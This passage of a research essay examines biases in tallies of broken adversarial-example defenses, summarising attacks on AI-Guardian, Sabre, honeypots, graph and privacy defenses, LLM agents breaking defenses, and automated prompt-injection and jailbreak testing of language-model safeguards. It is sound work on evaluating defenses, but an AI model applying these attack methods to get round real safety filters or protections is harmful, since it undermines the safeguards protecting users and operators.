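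Motives are harder still to determine, because researchers seldom state them. In the 2023 study, Olszewski and colleagues counted 269 papers whose data was unavailable, and about 90% of them gave no reason. The others cited sensitive or proprietary data. The paper has no similar count for withheld code, but there is little reason to expect researchers to explain that more often. The direction of the bias at this step is therefore unknown, so any correction of a break rate for it would be a guess.

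A study could settle the question by taking a fixed list, such as every uncertified defense at several conferences, and recording which ones had working code at publication. Attackers would then put equal effort into random samples of defenses with and without code. For a defense without code, they would ask its researchers for a copy, or rebuild it and have the researchers confirm that the rebuilt version was faithful. The two groups' failure rates and sizes would give the selection ratio for this step. To measure separately how much access to code increases attack power, the organizers could give some attackers an open defense's code and others only the paper.

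The obstacle to the study is the amount of work. It would need about 80 defenses in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 60% and 80% at the usual level of statistical significance. The total, about 160, is twelve times as many as Tramèr and colleagues attacked by hand.

### What automated attackers change

Language models could make a study of that size practical if they were good enough at breaking defenses. *AutoAdvExBench* tests this with agents, which are language models that can run code, read the output and try again. An agent gets a defense's code and 1,000 images, and has to return the images altered by no more than a standard limit. The defense counts as broken if its accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the originals. This criterion doesn't depend on what the defense's paper claimed, so the results aren't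 directly comparable to the break rates in the earlier studies.

In the March 2025 version of *AutoAdvExBench*, the best agent used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and broke 11 of the 51 implementations from the 46 papers. The final version, from July 2025, reports higher figures, with Claude Opus 4 breaking 30% of the real defenses and several agents together breaking 37%.

The March version breaks the task into steps, and 29 of the Claude 3.7 Sonnet agent's 40 failures came before the defense could be attacked. The agent got 31 of the 51 implementations to process images in the required form and made 22 of those usable for calculating gradients, the step that made an attack possible. It carried out a simple one-step attack on 13 of the 22 and completed a full attack on 11, or half.

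In the March version, none of the agents broke any of the 16 implementations in TensorFlow 1, an outdated release of a widely used machine-learning library. They kept calling functions that don't exist in that release and spent most of their time on the resulting errors.

The benchmark also includes 24 defenses that Carlini and a colleague had rewritten in simple code for a self-study course. In the final version of the paper, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a success rate of 75% on these and 13% on the real defenses. (The March version gave both 13% and 17% for the real ones.) The strongest combination of agents broke 87% of the course defenses and 37% of the real ones.

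Part of this gap may arise because the course uses defenses that make good exercises, presumably ones that students can break. But the developers also gave agents the published attack on a defense, when one existed, and it did not help much. The agents apparently had more trouble handling the code than coming up with attacks.

A break rate from agents like these partly measures how old and untidy the code is. The remaining 63% should therefore not be treated as survivors. But not all of them should be attributed to the agents' weakness, since the collection contains several refinements of adversarial training, the method that held up best in the earlier samples.

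These results are more than a year old, and much stronger models have appeared since, so 37% is probably too low for current agents. No rerun with 2026 models seems to be public, so the size of the gap is unknown. Agents appear to be improving rapidly at related tasks. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents devised attacks that outperformed more than 30 existing methods against two defended language models with public weights.

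The price of an attack matters as much as the attacker's skill. The March 2025 agents cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense, depending on the model. At these prices, an attacker has little reason to test only some defenses. Which defenses enter a sample could then depend mainly on whether their code runs, so cheaper attacks may make bias from missing code more important.

### Public and proprietary defenses for language models

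There seems to be no comparable count of language-model defenses that come with working code, but some automated tests cover several defenses. *AutoDojo* (June 2026) ran an automated attacker against ten defenses that protect tool-using agents from prompt injection. When the agent used the small model GPT-4o-mini, five of the ten kept the success of fixed, prewritten attacks close to zero. The automated attacker regained success against four of those five, but not against Progent. Across the experiments, most of the defenses that gave real protection constrain the system around the model rather than change its instructions or filter its input.

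This kind of attacker needs less access than a gradient attack. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026), which presents another defense, used the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro to rewrite each malicious instruction over six rounds, based on the results of earlier attempts. The attacker needs no weights or gradients, only a defended system it can run repeatedly. Researchers could provide this access by letting outsiders send inputs to a running copy, even if they kept the code private.

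Developers can easily try a ready-made attacker like AutoDojo on their own defenses, but they don't always publish the results. *APEX* (October 2026), a paper on protecting agents, mentions in an appendix that its developers tried AutoDojo in one setting and saw little improvement over the original attacks. They left that setting out of their reported adaptive tests because it put too little pressure on the defense. Without the numbers, readers can't tell whether the defense is strong or the attack works badly on the model the developers used.

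Proprietary defenses are the hardest to examine. Outsiders can send requests to a commercial chatbot and read its answers, but they usually can't inspect its defenses or run them separately, and the company can change them at any time. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about language models, noted in June that Anthropic still claimed nobody had found a "universal jailbreak" for its Claude Mythos model. The company described the jailbreak that had prompted a response from the US government as potentially "narrow, non-universal", which is consistent with that claim.

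An outsider could refute that claim by finding a universal jailbreak. But the failure to find one is weaker evidence than survival in the white-box studies, where the attackers had full access to the defense. Researchers can include a proprietary defense in such a study only if the company grants access, and the company can then decide who attacks it and what they may publish.

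## Which defenses attract attackers

Attackers who have working code for many defenses still need to choose among them, and they tend to choose prominent ones. Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen defenses, all from papers at leading conferences. In *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, a blog post about the same attacks, Carlini (2020) wrote that the thirteen "looked interesting". He also estimated that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS had each just received 50 to 100 submissions on defenses, so a typical defense paper had little chance of being among the thirteen.

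This preference biases a break rate if prominent defenses are flawed more often, or less often, than obscure ones.

### What attackers gain from a break

According to *AutoAdvExBench*, academics typically don't regard breaking a single defense as a research contribution, and published attack papers tend to describe a failure that affects around eight to thirteen defenses at once. Single breaks get little credit partly because they have become easy. *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* says that a break usually takes a few hours and requires no new technical ideas.

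An attacker who wants to publish can break several defenses in one paper, or break a single well-known defense. An obscure defense with an unusual design is a poor target for either kind of paper, because it has too little in common with other defenses to illustrate a shared failure, and few people would read a paper about it alone.

Attackers tend to prefer breaking defenses in batches, but Carlini broke AI-Guardian and Sabre in separate papers. Both defenses appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer security conference, AI-Guardian in 2023 and Sabre in 2024.

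### AI-Guardian

Before classifying an image, AI-Guardian's server overwrites some of its pixels with a secret pattern. The developers trained the model to give shuffled labels whenever an image contains this pattern, and the server translates the labels back. An attacker can inspect the model but doesn't know the pattern, its position or the shuffle, so the attacker's adversarial images should stop working once the server adds the pattern.

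Carlini recovered the three parts of the secret in turn. He first changed one pixel at a time to find the pixels that had no effect on the output, which were the ones the server overwrote. This takes 785 queries for a 28-by-28 picture of a digit. He then tested which wrong label was easiest to produce for each digit, which revealed the shuffle. Finally, he adjusted a trial pattern until his copy of the system gave the same outputs as the real one.

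Once the secret was known, AI-Guardian offered no more protection than an undefended model. According to the attack paper, robustness fell from a claimed 98% to 8%. The 8% is apparently the share of images that the attack failed to move into the specific wrong class it targeted, since accuracy fell to 0%.

*A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* gives two reasons for choosing this defense: a top security conference had accepted it, and it was "obviously insecure". The developers had reported, for example, that attackers succeeded less than 15% of the time even when they could replace the central 90% of an image. They also reported a success rate of at most 30% for attackers who could change every pixel by 2 on a scale from 0 to 1, though a change of 1 is enough to turn any image into any other.

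AI-Guardian's obvious weakness would probably not have attracted an attack if the paper hadn't appeared at a conference. In his 2020 post, Carlini wrote that many defenses posted only on arXiv have obvious flaws, and that this didn't worry him because conferences never accept them. An obscure paper with the same impossible results would have been one of many. Carlini also heard about AI-Guardian through a personal connection, Tramèr.

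Carlini also used the attack to test whether a language model could work as a research assistant. He told GPT-4 what to write and wrote none of the attack code himself. This gave the paper a result beyond breaking the defense. The test required a new defense, and Carlini took the conference's acceptance of AI-Guardian as a sign that it was new.

### Sabre

Sabre filters each image before passing it to a classifier. Its developers claimed that it cut the success rate of the best attacks on CIFAR-10 from 29% to 11%. Carlini traced the result to an error in their test code (*Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, 2024). The code used an approximation that Athalye and colleagues devised for cleaning steps with no usable gradient. Sabre's filter had a usable gradient, so the approximation weakened the attack.

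The developers released three more versions in response, and Carlini attacked each by changing one line of code or less.

| Version | Developers' change | Attacker's change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | | Removed the approximation | 0% accuracy on digits and CIFAR-10 |
| Second | Added rounding of pixel values | Applied the approximation to the rounding | Attacks succeed on 21% of digits and on all CIFAR-10 images |
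| Third | Changed about 300 lines and added a different rounding step | Switched off the new rounding while searching for harmful changes | 0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
| Fourth | Removed all rounding | Reversed the direction of the attack's steps | 4% accuracy |

The second attack only partly succeeded on digits, because rounding every pixel to black or white gives some protection. But rounding alone had held attacks to a 13% success rate in 2017, so Sabre made rounding less effective. The CIFAR-10 result for that version comes from a model Carlini trained himself, because the developers had not yet supplied theirs. The developers accepted that the first attack worked. Carlini sent them the altered images from the fourth attack, but they did not confirm the result.

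They also told him that they had meant Sabre to resist only the attacks tested in their paper. That intention doesn't justify the published claim that Sabre was virtually as robust to adaptive attacks as to weak ones.

Carlini doesn't explain in the attack paper why he chose Sabre, but his blog post makes it fairly clear that the conference played a role. Carlini (2024), *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, has the conference in its title and never names Sabre. He wrote the post to draw attention to reviewing, after the conference had accepted papers with impossible results two years in a row. An impossible result in an unreviewed paper would not have served that purpose. One of Sabre's results was an accuracy above 60% on digits when attackers could change each pixel by 0.5. Such an attacker can turn every image the same gray, so no classifier can do better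 than 10% on the ten possible digits.

Sabre's prominence also led to more persistent examination. When the developers said they had another fix but didn't supply it, Carlini emailed them six times in six weeks and then asked the conference's program chairs to help, which isn't possible for a paper that exists only on arXiv. If attackers are generally this persistent with prominent defenses, attack power is higher for those defenses, and a flawed one is less likely to remain unbroken than an equally flawed obscure one. The repeated attacks should still count as only one break, because the four versions are attempts to implement one published defense.

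Even a defense accepted at a leading conference may still go unattacked. By May 2024, Carlini had broken more than 30 published defenses and about a dozen unpublished ones. He thought that hundreds or even thousands of people could do the same, and was surprised that dozens weren't competing to break papers from the most prestigious conferences. He offered to buy dinner for anyone who broke the next defense at one of four leading security conferences before he did. He excluded machine-learning conferences from the offer ("too many of those"), but asked people to send him other breaks too.

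### Fields that attackers reached later

How much attention a defense gets from attackers also depends on its field. A graph neural network classifies items partly by the links between them. For example, it may classify a research paper partly by the papers it cites. An attacker tries to cause errors by adding or removing a few links. In 2022, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues wrote in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* that graph researchers had "completely ignored" the lesson of the image studies. Hardly any of them had tested a defense with an adaptive attack.

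One team sorted 49 defenses from major conferences and journals by type and attacked seven. For each type, they usually chose the most cited defense, preferring well-known venues and public code. They chose the seven before running any experiments and reported all seven results.

| Type of defense | Found | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Cleans the graph before training | 7 | Jaccard-GCN, SVD-GCN |
| Learns a better graph during training | 4 | ProGNN |
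| Changes the training in other ways | 10 | GRAND |
| Weights links by a rule | 5 | GNNGuard |
| Weights links by a probability model | 6 | RGCN |
| Combines information from neighbors robustly | 4 | Soft-Median-GDC |
| Adversarial training and similar methods | 10 | None |
| Miscellaneous | 3 | None |

Mujkanovic and colleagues measured accuracy as the attacker changed more links, and compared attacks by the area under the resulting curves. This area was 40% lower on average under adaptive attacks than under attacks prepared on an undefended network. None of the seven defenses was as robust as its developers had reported. Almost half did worse than the undefended network, and most of the others made little difference. GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC kept some of their advantage in some settings.

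All seven defenses fell short of their published claims, but only roughly five count as broken if that means adding no real robustness. GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC, which had some real benefit, represent types with 14 of the 36 defenses in the six types sampled. Weighting by type would therefore raise the share with some real benefit from 29% to 39%, provided that less cited defenses behave like the most cited one of their type. The study can't test that assumption because it includes only the most cited defense for most types.

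Attackers seem to have overlooked some easy targets. The team needed about half an hour for a first working attack on Jaccard-GCN and three days for one on SVD-GCN, two of the most popular defenses in the field. Other researchers cited these defenses, but few of them were designing adaptive attacks. In 2021, counting published breaks would have revealed very little about how well graph defenses worked.

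Many privacy defenses try to prevent membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, studied four peer-reviewed defenses and one training method not designed as a defense. They left out four well-known defenses that others had already circumvented.

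Because earlier attacks had focused on prominent defenses, the 2024 study sampled less prominent ones. Both sets of attacks are therefore needed to cover the best-known failures and the defenses that attackers reached later. Defenses in both groups did badly, so flawed claims were not confined to the most famous ones. But all the purpose-built defenses in the 2024 study had passed peer review, so it did not test unpublished ones.

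How badly the four defenses did depends on the measure. One of them, HAMP, hides how confident the model is in its answers. Against it, the standard attack identified 2.1% of the training records while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the others. An attack designed by Aerni and colleagues, which used only the predicted labels, identified almost three times as many. This is a break in the ordinary sense, because the defense did much worse on the usual measure against a better attack.

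Their largest figures come from using a different measure. Earlier evaluations averaged over all records, which can hide the complete exposure of a few people. On an undefended model, the standard attack found 4% of training records overall, but found the most vulnerable record 99.9% of the time. The team therefore planted unusual records, such as mislabeled pictures, and measured how often attacks found them. These rates were between 2 and more than 50 times the averages. A defense that trains its final model only on synthetic images had seemed to be one of the most private, but attacks found 72.2% of its planted records.

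DP-SGD, a standard method that adds noise during training, protected these records better than any of the defenses when the team tuned it for similar accuracy. This is good evidence against using the defenses, but weaker evidence that their developers' original claims were false, because many of those claims were about averages.

### Whether prominent defenses fail more often

Peer review should remove some of the worst papers. If conferences reject most of the obviously flawed defenses that Carlini described, the defenses that attackers ignore will fail more often than those in the tallies, and the published break rates will be lower than the rate for the literature as a whole.

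AI-Guardian and Sabre show that reviewers miss some obvious flaws. To show this for Sabre, Carlini gave GPT-4 a published checklist and parts of the paper, and told it where to look. GPT-4 identified two results that no correct test could have produced. Sabre's developers objected that language models make factual errors and shouldn't judge research, but Carlini had checked both answers himself.

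Reviewers may also favor flawed papers unintentionally. Carlini argues that a claim of near-perfect robustness is more tempting to accept than a marginal improvement. He had gone further in 2020, writing that a defense apparently had to work under every threat model, preferably with very high accuracy, to be accepted at all, and that good papers with narrower claims were being rejected. This is one experienced attacker's opinion, which he doesn't support with a count of accepted and rejected papers.

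There is still good reason to expect bold claims to fail more often. Suppose two defenses both have a true robust accuracy of 45%, but one team reports 47% and the other reports 90%. Only the second claim is badly wrong. A conference that prefers the more impressive number will accept the flawed paper.

These two effects can cancel out. Suppose a conference receives 100 defense papers, of which 80 are flawed, 40 of them obviously. Reviewers reject all of the obviously flawed papers, but they accept half of the other 40 because the results are striking. They accept only a quarter of the 20 sound papers, whose claims are more modest. The conference therefore accepts 20 flawed papers and 5 sound ones, so 80% of the accepted papers are flawed, the same share as among the submissions.

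If the reviewers overlook half of the obvious flaws and accept half of those papers too, the conference has 30 flawed papers and 5 sound ones. That makes the flawed share 86% and the selection ratio for this step 1.5. With stricter reviewers or less interest in striking results, the ratio would fall below one. Carlini also blames a shortage of qualified reviewers, which lets some defenses in by luck. Accepting papers by luck alone would bring the ratio closer to one.

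### Measuring the effect of prominence

The tallies can't show which effect is larger, because nearly all the defenses in them come from leading venues. Some proposed samples would have a similar problem. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) suggests testing AI agents on defense code from GitHub, a site where programmers share projects. The sample would include only actively maintained projects with more than 100 stars, which users give to projects they like or want to follow. This filter is reasonable for testing agents on realistic code, but the resulting break rate would describe only popular projects.

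Talluri also wants projects created after the tested models' training data ends, so that the models can't have seen them. New projects have had little time to collect 100 stars, so those that qualify would be the ones that became popular quickly, perhaps because a famous laboratory released them or because their claims were striking. Sampling separately from projects with few, some and many stars would avoid this bias, as long as the results were weighted by the number of projects in each group.

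To test directly whether prominent defenses attract more attacks, researchers could start with every defense posted in a given year. After twelve months, they would exclude any that outsiders had already attacked and record the venue, citations and repository stars of the rest. The exclusion is needed because attack papers cite their targets, so an attack can raise a defense's citation count. Researchers would then track attacks on the remaining defenses for several more years.

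Researchers would also need to know whether prominent defenses are flawed more often than obscure ones. To find out, they would have attackers spend equal time on random samples of each, ideally without telling them which defenses were prominent.

An example shows why both measurements are necessary. Suppose 200 of 1,000 defenses are prominent, and attackers examine 40 of those but only 8 of the other 800. They break every flawed defense they examine. If 70% of the prominent defenses and 90% of the others are flawed, the expected break rate among the examined defenses is 73%, while the true failure rate among all 1,000 is 86%. If the two percentages are swapped, the break rate is 87% and the failure rate is 74%. The same preference for prominent targets makes the estimate about 13 points too low in the first case and 13 points too high in the second.

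## Easy targets, excluded types and unreported failed attacks

Attackers who can choose among several prominent defenses may choose the ones that look easy to break. They may also exclude whole types of defense or leave failed attacks unreported. All three habits would usually push the break rate above the failure rate, but the evidence for them differs a lot.

### Choosing what looks weak

Tramèr and colleagues give a reason for choosing each of their thirteen defenses. The table groups the defenses by what seems to be the main reason, although several would fit in more than one row.

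| Main reason | Defenses |
|---|---|
| Grounds for doubt | k-Winners-Take-All, The Odds are Odd, Error Correcting Codes, Ensemble Diversity, ME-Net |
| Unusual approach or setting | Robust Sparse Fourier Transform (for attacks on a few pixels), EMPIR, Temporal Dependency (for speech) |
| Hard to attack or evaluate | Generative Classifiers, Mixup Inference, Turning a Weakness into a Strength |
| Looked strong | Rethinking Softmax Cross Entropy, Asymmetrical Adversarial Training |

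The attackers said nothing in favor of The Odds are Odd, one of the five doubtful defenses, except that it is simple. They thought it relied on a "common misconception", that the quirks of standard adversarial examples appear in all adversarial examples. They also doubted the other four, but had some reason to think each might work. Most earlier attempts to combine several models had failed, for example, but Ensemble Diversity seemed to be among the strongest defenses of that type.

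The attackers had the opposite motive for choosing Asymmetrical Adversarial Training, which they at first expected to resist their attacks. The defense uses adversarial training to build a separate detector for each class. The attackers then noticed that the paper's own adaptive attack tried to fool the detectors for every incorrect class, although it needed to fool only the detector for the class the model predicted. A better-aimed attack cut robust accuracy from 30% to 11% in one version of the defense and from 55% to 37% in another.

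Without the five doubtful defenses, the sample still has eight broken defenses out of eight. If half of such defenses were sound, the chance that eight chosen without regard to weakness would all be flawed is 1 in 256. Including doubtful defenses therefore can't by itself explain why every defense in the sample was broken.

Suspicion of implausible results may still have mattered more than the attackers' stated reasons suggest. The attackers say they chose the Fourier defense because few defenses address attacks on a small number of pixels. But its paper claimed over 75% accuracy on handwritten digits after 55 pixel changes, even though 25 changes are enough to make people read a different digit. An attacker who notices such a claim while browsing may be drawn to the defense without listing the claim as a reason.

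A later target clearly stood out for its apparent strength. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) broke a defense that takes several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions and combines predictions from different layers of the network. It had held up well against AutoAttack. When its developers let an attack change a blank image without limit until the model classified it as a cat, the image had catlike features, a kind of result earlier researchers had observed in robust models.

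One person's taste has a large influence on which defenses end up in these samples. In *Why I attack*, Carlini (2024) writes that he has co-authored more attacks on adversarial example defenses than everyone else in the field combined. He says he does it mainly because he enjoys solving puzzles, which could draw him to hard targets as easily as to weak ones. He openly chose AI-Guardian partly because it was weak, but that paper covered a single defense. There is much less evidence of such selection in the batches of defenses behind the well-known tallies.

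### How little a break can cost

Attackers have more reason to choose their targets carefully when each attack takes weeks, but some attacks are quick, such as the one on the honeypot defense. *Gotta Catch 'Em All* (2019) proposed training a model with hidden "trapdoors", patterns that push any image containing them into a particular wrong class. An attack that follows the gradient tends to find the trapdoors, so its images produce a recognizable pattern of activations in the network. The defense rejects any image whose activations are too similar to that pattern.

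The honeypot defense's developers measured detection by the chance that the detector rates a random adversarial image as more suspicious than a random ordinary one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. They reported at least 0.97 against earlier attacks and 0.76 against their strongest adaptive attack. *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (Carlini, 2020) lowered the score to 0.02.

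His attack alternates between two goals. While the model still labels the image correctly, each step pushes the model toward an error. Once the label is wrong, each step makes the detector less likely to flag the image. These goals often conflict, so when a step is meant to cause an error, he removes the part that would make the image easier to detect. An attacker who doesn't know the signature can estimate it by making many adversarial examples and averaging their activations.

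Carlini (2020) published a recording of an entire attack in *Realtime Screen Recording of Breaking a Defense to Adversarial Examples*. He had reproduced the developers' own attack results after 44 minutes, made the detector perform worse than guessing after 72, and finished after 142. He calls two and a half hours "not an atypical amount of time" and says the attacks on the thirteen defenses took about as long.

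That figure comes from a very experienced attacker who had working code and a trained model from the developers. It also excludes the work of choosing a target and writing up the result. The thirteen breaks took four researchers two months altogether.

Quick attacks can affect the break rate in two ways. An attacker who needs only an afternoon per defense can try defenses that look strong, which weakens selection for easy targets. But the attacker can also easily drop a defense that resists for an afternoon and never mention it.

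The honeypot case also shows why it matters which version of a defense was attacked. The developers responded by adding randomness and further layers, and their 2020 conference paper describes this amended defense, which Carlini did not test. The evidence that September therefore did not justify counting the conference version as broken. Nine months later, *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021) reported an attack that evaded a version with randomized signatures, and the developers confirmed that it worked.

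### Defenses with proofs

The proof behind a certified defense gives a lower bound on the model's robust accuracy, whereas an attack gives only an upper bound. If the proof covers 40 of 100 test images, no permitted alteration can make the model misclassify those 40. An attacker who uses only permitted alterations can contradict the claim only if the proof or the code that implements it contains a mistake.

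Zhang and colleagues describe two ways to get such a guarantee. One is to train the model to raise a lower limit on its robustness that is easy enough to compute. The other, randomized smoothing, adds noise to many copies of each image, often around 1,000, and combines the model's predictions to give a probabilistic guarantee.

Attackers have little reason to spend time on claims that are almost certainly true, so break counts usually omit certified defenses. Athalye and colleagues left out two from ICLR 2018. Counting them as sound lowers the break rate from 78% (seven of nine) to 64% (seven of eleven). They also left out one paper because it claimed only black-box robustness, against attackers who can't see inside the model. Adding it as well gives a rate of 58% if its claim is true and 67% if it is false.

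Leaving out certified defenses does not bias an estimate of how often uncertified defenses fail. But 78% is too high as a failure rate for defenses in general, because nearly all the excluded claims are true. The size of the error is much less certain, since two papers out of twelve at one conference are a poor guide to the share of certified defenses in the literature. A certified defense can also be sound but guarantee so little, such as correct answers on only a tenth of images, that few people would want to rely on it.

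### One defense per idea

Tramèr and colleagues chose one defense per idea where they could, and *AutoAdvExBench* kept only one or a few of the dozens of variants of adversarial training. This saves work but excludes most papers on adversarial training, the type of defense that has best withstood attacks.

None of the thirteen defenses simply refines adversarial training, but the attackers repeatedly used that method for comparison. ME-Net kept 32% accuracy when its developers combined it with adversarial training, while adversarial training alone kept over 40% on the same type of network. The better version of Asymmetrical Adversarial Training kept 37% and also did worse than ordinary adversarial training.

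A sample with one defense per idea estimates the share of ideas that fail, which can differ from the share of papers that fail. The 2018 sample was not limited to one defense per idea, so both shares can be calculated from it. Two of its nine papers cover adversarial training and a close relative, and the claims in both held up. Two others, PixelDefend and Defense-GAN, rebuild each image with a generative model before classifying it, and Athalye and colleagues call the intuition behind them nearly identical. If each pair counts as one idea, six of seven ideas failed (86%), compared with seven of nine papers (78%).

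The share of flawed defenses can be much higher among attacked papers than in the whole literature when many papers propose variants of one method. In an invented literature of 100 papers, 60 propose variants of a single method, and only 6 of those are flawed. The other 40 each propose a separate idea, and 36 are flawed, which makes 42% of the literature flawed. If attackers pick one paper at random for each idea, they test 41 defenses and should expect about 36 of them, or 88%, to be flawed.

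| | Papers | Flawed papers | Ideas | Flawed picks, one per idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variants of one method | 60 | 6 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Separate ideas | 40 | 36 | 40 | 36 |
| All | 100 | 42 (42%) | 41 | 36.1 (88%) |

Most papers in this literature are sound, but attackers who tested one defense for each of the 41 ideas would report a break rate of about 88%. If they tested only thirteen of the ideas, chosen at random, they would miss the successful method 68% of the time, and all thirteen defenses would break about one time in seven.

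The 88% is the relevant figure for someone judging a defense built on a new idea, while someone who picks a paper at random from this literature should expect a 42% chance that it is flawed. If most defenses in the crowded family were flawed instead, the percentage could be higher for papers than for ideas. For example, with 54 of the 60 variants flawed and 36 of the separate ideas sound, 58% of papers would be flawed but only 12% of ideas.

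Among defenses for image classifiers, the family with the most papers is adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues write that other empirical defenses (those without proofs) "all end up broken without exception". This is an attacker's summary rather than a count, but it fits the pattern in the first example. A sample with one defense per idea therefore quite likely overstates the share of flawed papers, although nobody has counted the papers in each family carefully enough to say by how much.

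### Attacks that failed and went unreported

Readers can't calculate the break rate from published breaks alone, because they don't know how many defenses the attackers tried. Ten published breaks would mean a break rate of 100% if the attackers tried ten defenses, but 50% if they tried twenty and didn't report the ten that resisted.

The ten defenses that resisted may also be flawed, since the attacks may have been too weak, as *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) points out. If attackers break 80% of the flawed defenses they examine, ten breaks suggest that about 12.5 of the twenty defenses, or 63%, are flawed. Publishing failed attacks would therefore correct the estimate for unreported results but not for flaws the attackers missed.

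As a partial remedy, the 2022 paper proposes planting adversarial examples in a defended model and checking whether the attack finds them. An attack that misses them is too weak to show anything about the defense. When Zhang and colleagues ran this test on the original evaluation of the defense they were attacking, the evaluation passed only 60% of the time. An attack that passed nearly every time would be worth reporting even if it failed to break the defense.

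Attackers also leave some successful attacks unpublished, since a single break earns little academic credit. The bias depends on the difference between the rates at which they publish successes and failures. Suppose attackers try 20 flawed and 20 sound defenses and break all of the flawed ones and none of the sound ones. If they publish half of the breaks and a tenth of the failures, readers see ten breaks and two failures, a break rate of 83%. If they publish half of each, readers see the correct rate of 50%.

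The best-known tallies have some protection against unreported failed attacks. Tramèr and colleagues reported on every defense they had initially selected, and write that they "did not cherry-pick the defense evaluations" by result. They apparently added some targets later, since their reason for choosing EMPIR mentions the failure of two similar defenses, but adding targets doesn't hide failed attacks. They broke all thirteen defenses they reported on, so their true break rate would be 50% only if they had concealed another thirteen attacks that failed.

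Anyone can check whether the 2018 sample omits a relevant defense, because the conference's list of accepted papers is public. Athalye and colleagues reported the two claims they could not refute and an attack on Defense-GAN that succeeded only 45% of the time.

Papers about single defenses have neither protection. *AutoAdvExBench* counts over thirty peer-reviewed defenses that later attacks showed to be ineffective, including both the batches and defenses broken individually. There is no matching count of attempted attacks. Carlini says that when he breaks a defense, he typically writes a short paper, posts it online and moves on. He follows this routine after an attack succeeds, and papers devoted to one failed attack seem to be rare. Unreported failures are therefore plausible, but the evidence for them is indirect.

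Attackers could easily fix the underreporting of failed attacks by publicly naming their targets in advance. Carlini started recording his attack on the honeypot defense before he opened the code. If he had also announced the target that day, readers would have known about the attempt even if it had failed.

### Partial, disputed and corrected breaks

Published breaks can also be wrong. The first version of the attack on the "ensemble everything everywhere" defense altered images up to ten times more than the rules allowed. It ran in several stages, each measuring its changes from the previous stage's output instead of the original image, so the changes could add up. Stanislav Fort, one of the defense's two developers, found the bug.

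The attackers published a corrected version and merged it with the results of a second team attacking the same defense. The table shows robust accuracy on 100 test images from CIFAR-10 and from CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes. From the fourth row on, each attack adds one change to the attack before it.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
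| Standard gradient attack, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Search on a simplified copy of the defense | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Average over the defense's randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Further tuning | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The defense combines its predictions with an unusual rule that disrupts the gradient. The attackers searched for harmful changes to the images using a simplified copy of the defense, which replaced this rule with a plain average, then tested the altered images on the real defense. Of the steps after AutoAttack, this one made the largest difference on CIFAR-10 and the second largest on CIFAR-100.

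The defense is still broken after the correction, though it keeps some accuracy. The tested models come from the developers' public training code. Their paper reports slightly higher robustness for larger models that remain untested because the developers did not release them. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the altered images and checking them with a separate program, which would have caught the bug.

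Other disputes concern what the attackers broke. One paper in the 2018 sample includes a defense that rebuilds images from patches of other images. According to Athalye and colleagues, its developers said it might be stronger against an attacker who doesn't know exactly how the patching works. That would be a narrower claim than the one the attackers tested. With Sabre, the problem was the code. When Carlini ran the developers' own attack on the fourth version, accuracy was 100%, compared with 93% in their paper. He concluded that this version could not have produced the published results, so breaking it adds little to the case against the original paper.

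Some disputes are about the attacker's motives rather than the result. Carlini helped to break Glaze, a tool that adds slight noise to artists' images so that AI models trained on them work badly. Ben Zhao, whose research group made both Glaze and the honeypot defense, then criticized him on a public chat server. According to Carlini, Zhao accused him of not caring about improving security. Carlini had sent the group a draft to check for errors, but he published without waiting for a fix because artists can't take back images they have already posted.

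None of these disputes overturned a finding that a defense was broken, so there is little sign that false breaks inflate the tallies much. Developers have a strong motive to look for mistakes in an attack on their own work, as Fort did, but no such motive when the attack fails. A weak attack is therefore much less likely to be discovered than a false break.

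## The difference between unbroken and unexamined

A defense without a published break may have withstood years of expert attack, or no expert may ever have examined it. Only withstanding attack is a reason to trust it, and how strong a reason depends on how good the attacks were.

### Four kinds of unbroken defense

The evidence for a defense is weakest when only its own developers have attacked it. It is hard to be sure which defenses fit this description, because an outsider may have attacked one without reporting it, but there are past examples. Until 2022, no outsider had re-evaluated a detector by Yang and colleagues with a published robust accuracy of 99%. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* then reduced that accuracy to below 12%. The same paper reported the first break of a training method by Sarkar and colleagues, whose robust accuracy fell from 60% to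 about 1%. Both defenses had passed peer review, and neither had a published break as of 2021.

Other defenses have faced only a standard suite, usually AutoAttack, the four fixed attacks that Croce and Hein ran on every model in their survey. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers, uses AutoAttack as its entry test. Nicholas Carlini's *Initial Query*, a test question for language models, contains a copy of the leaderboard's CIFAR-10 ranking from 2024 or later. The top entry, a network design from a 2023 conference, has 71.07% accuracy under both AutoAttack and the best known attack. The leaderboard therefore had no record of a more effective attack on that model, but the two figures would match whether several experts had tried and failed to find one or nobody had tried.

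A good score against a standard attack suite is some evidence of robustness, but it can greatly overstate it. The "ensemble everything everywhere" defense kept 61.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, more than any CIFAR-10 model in Croce and Hein's survey under the same limit on pixel changes. An attack tailored to the defense cut its accuracy to 11.3%.

Adversarial training, as Madry and colleagues proposed it, is the best-known defense that attackers have tried and failed to get around. Its long record is discussed separately below.

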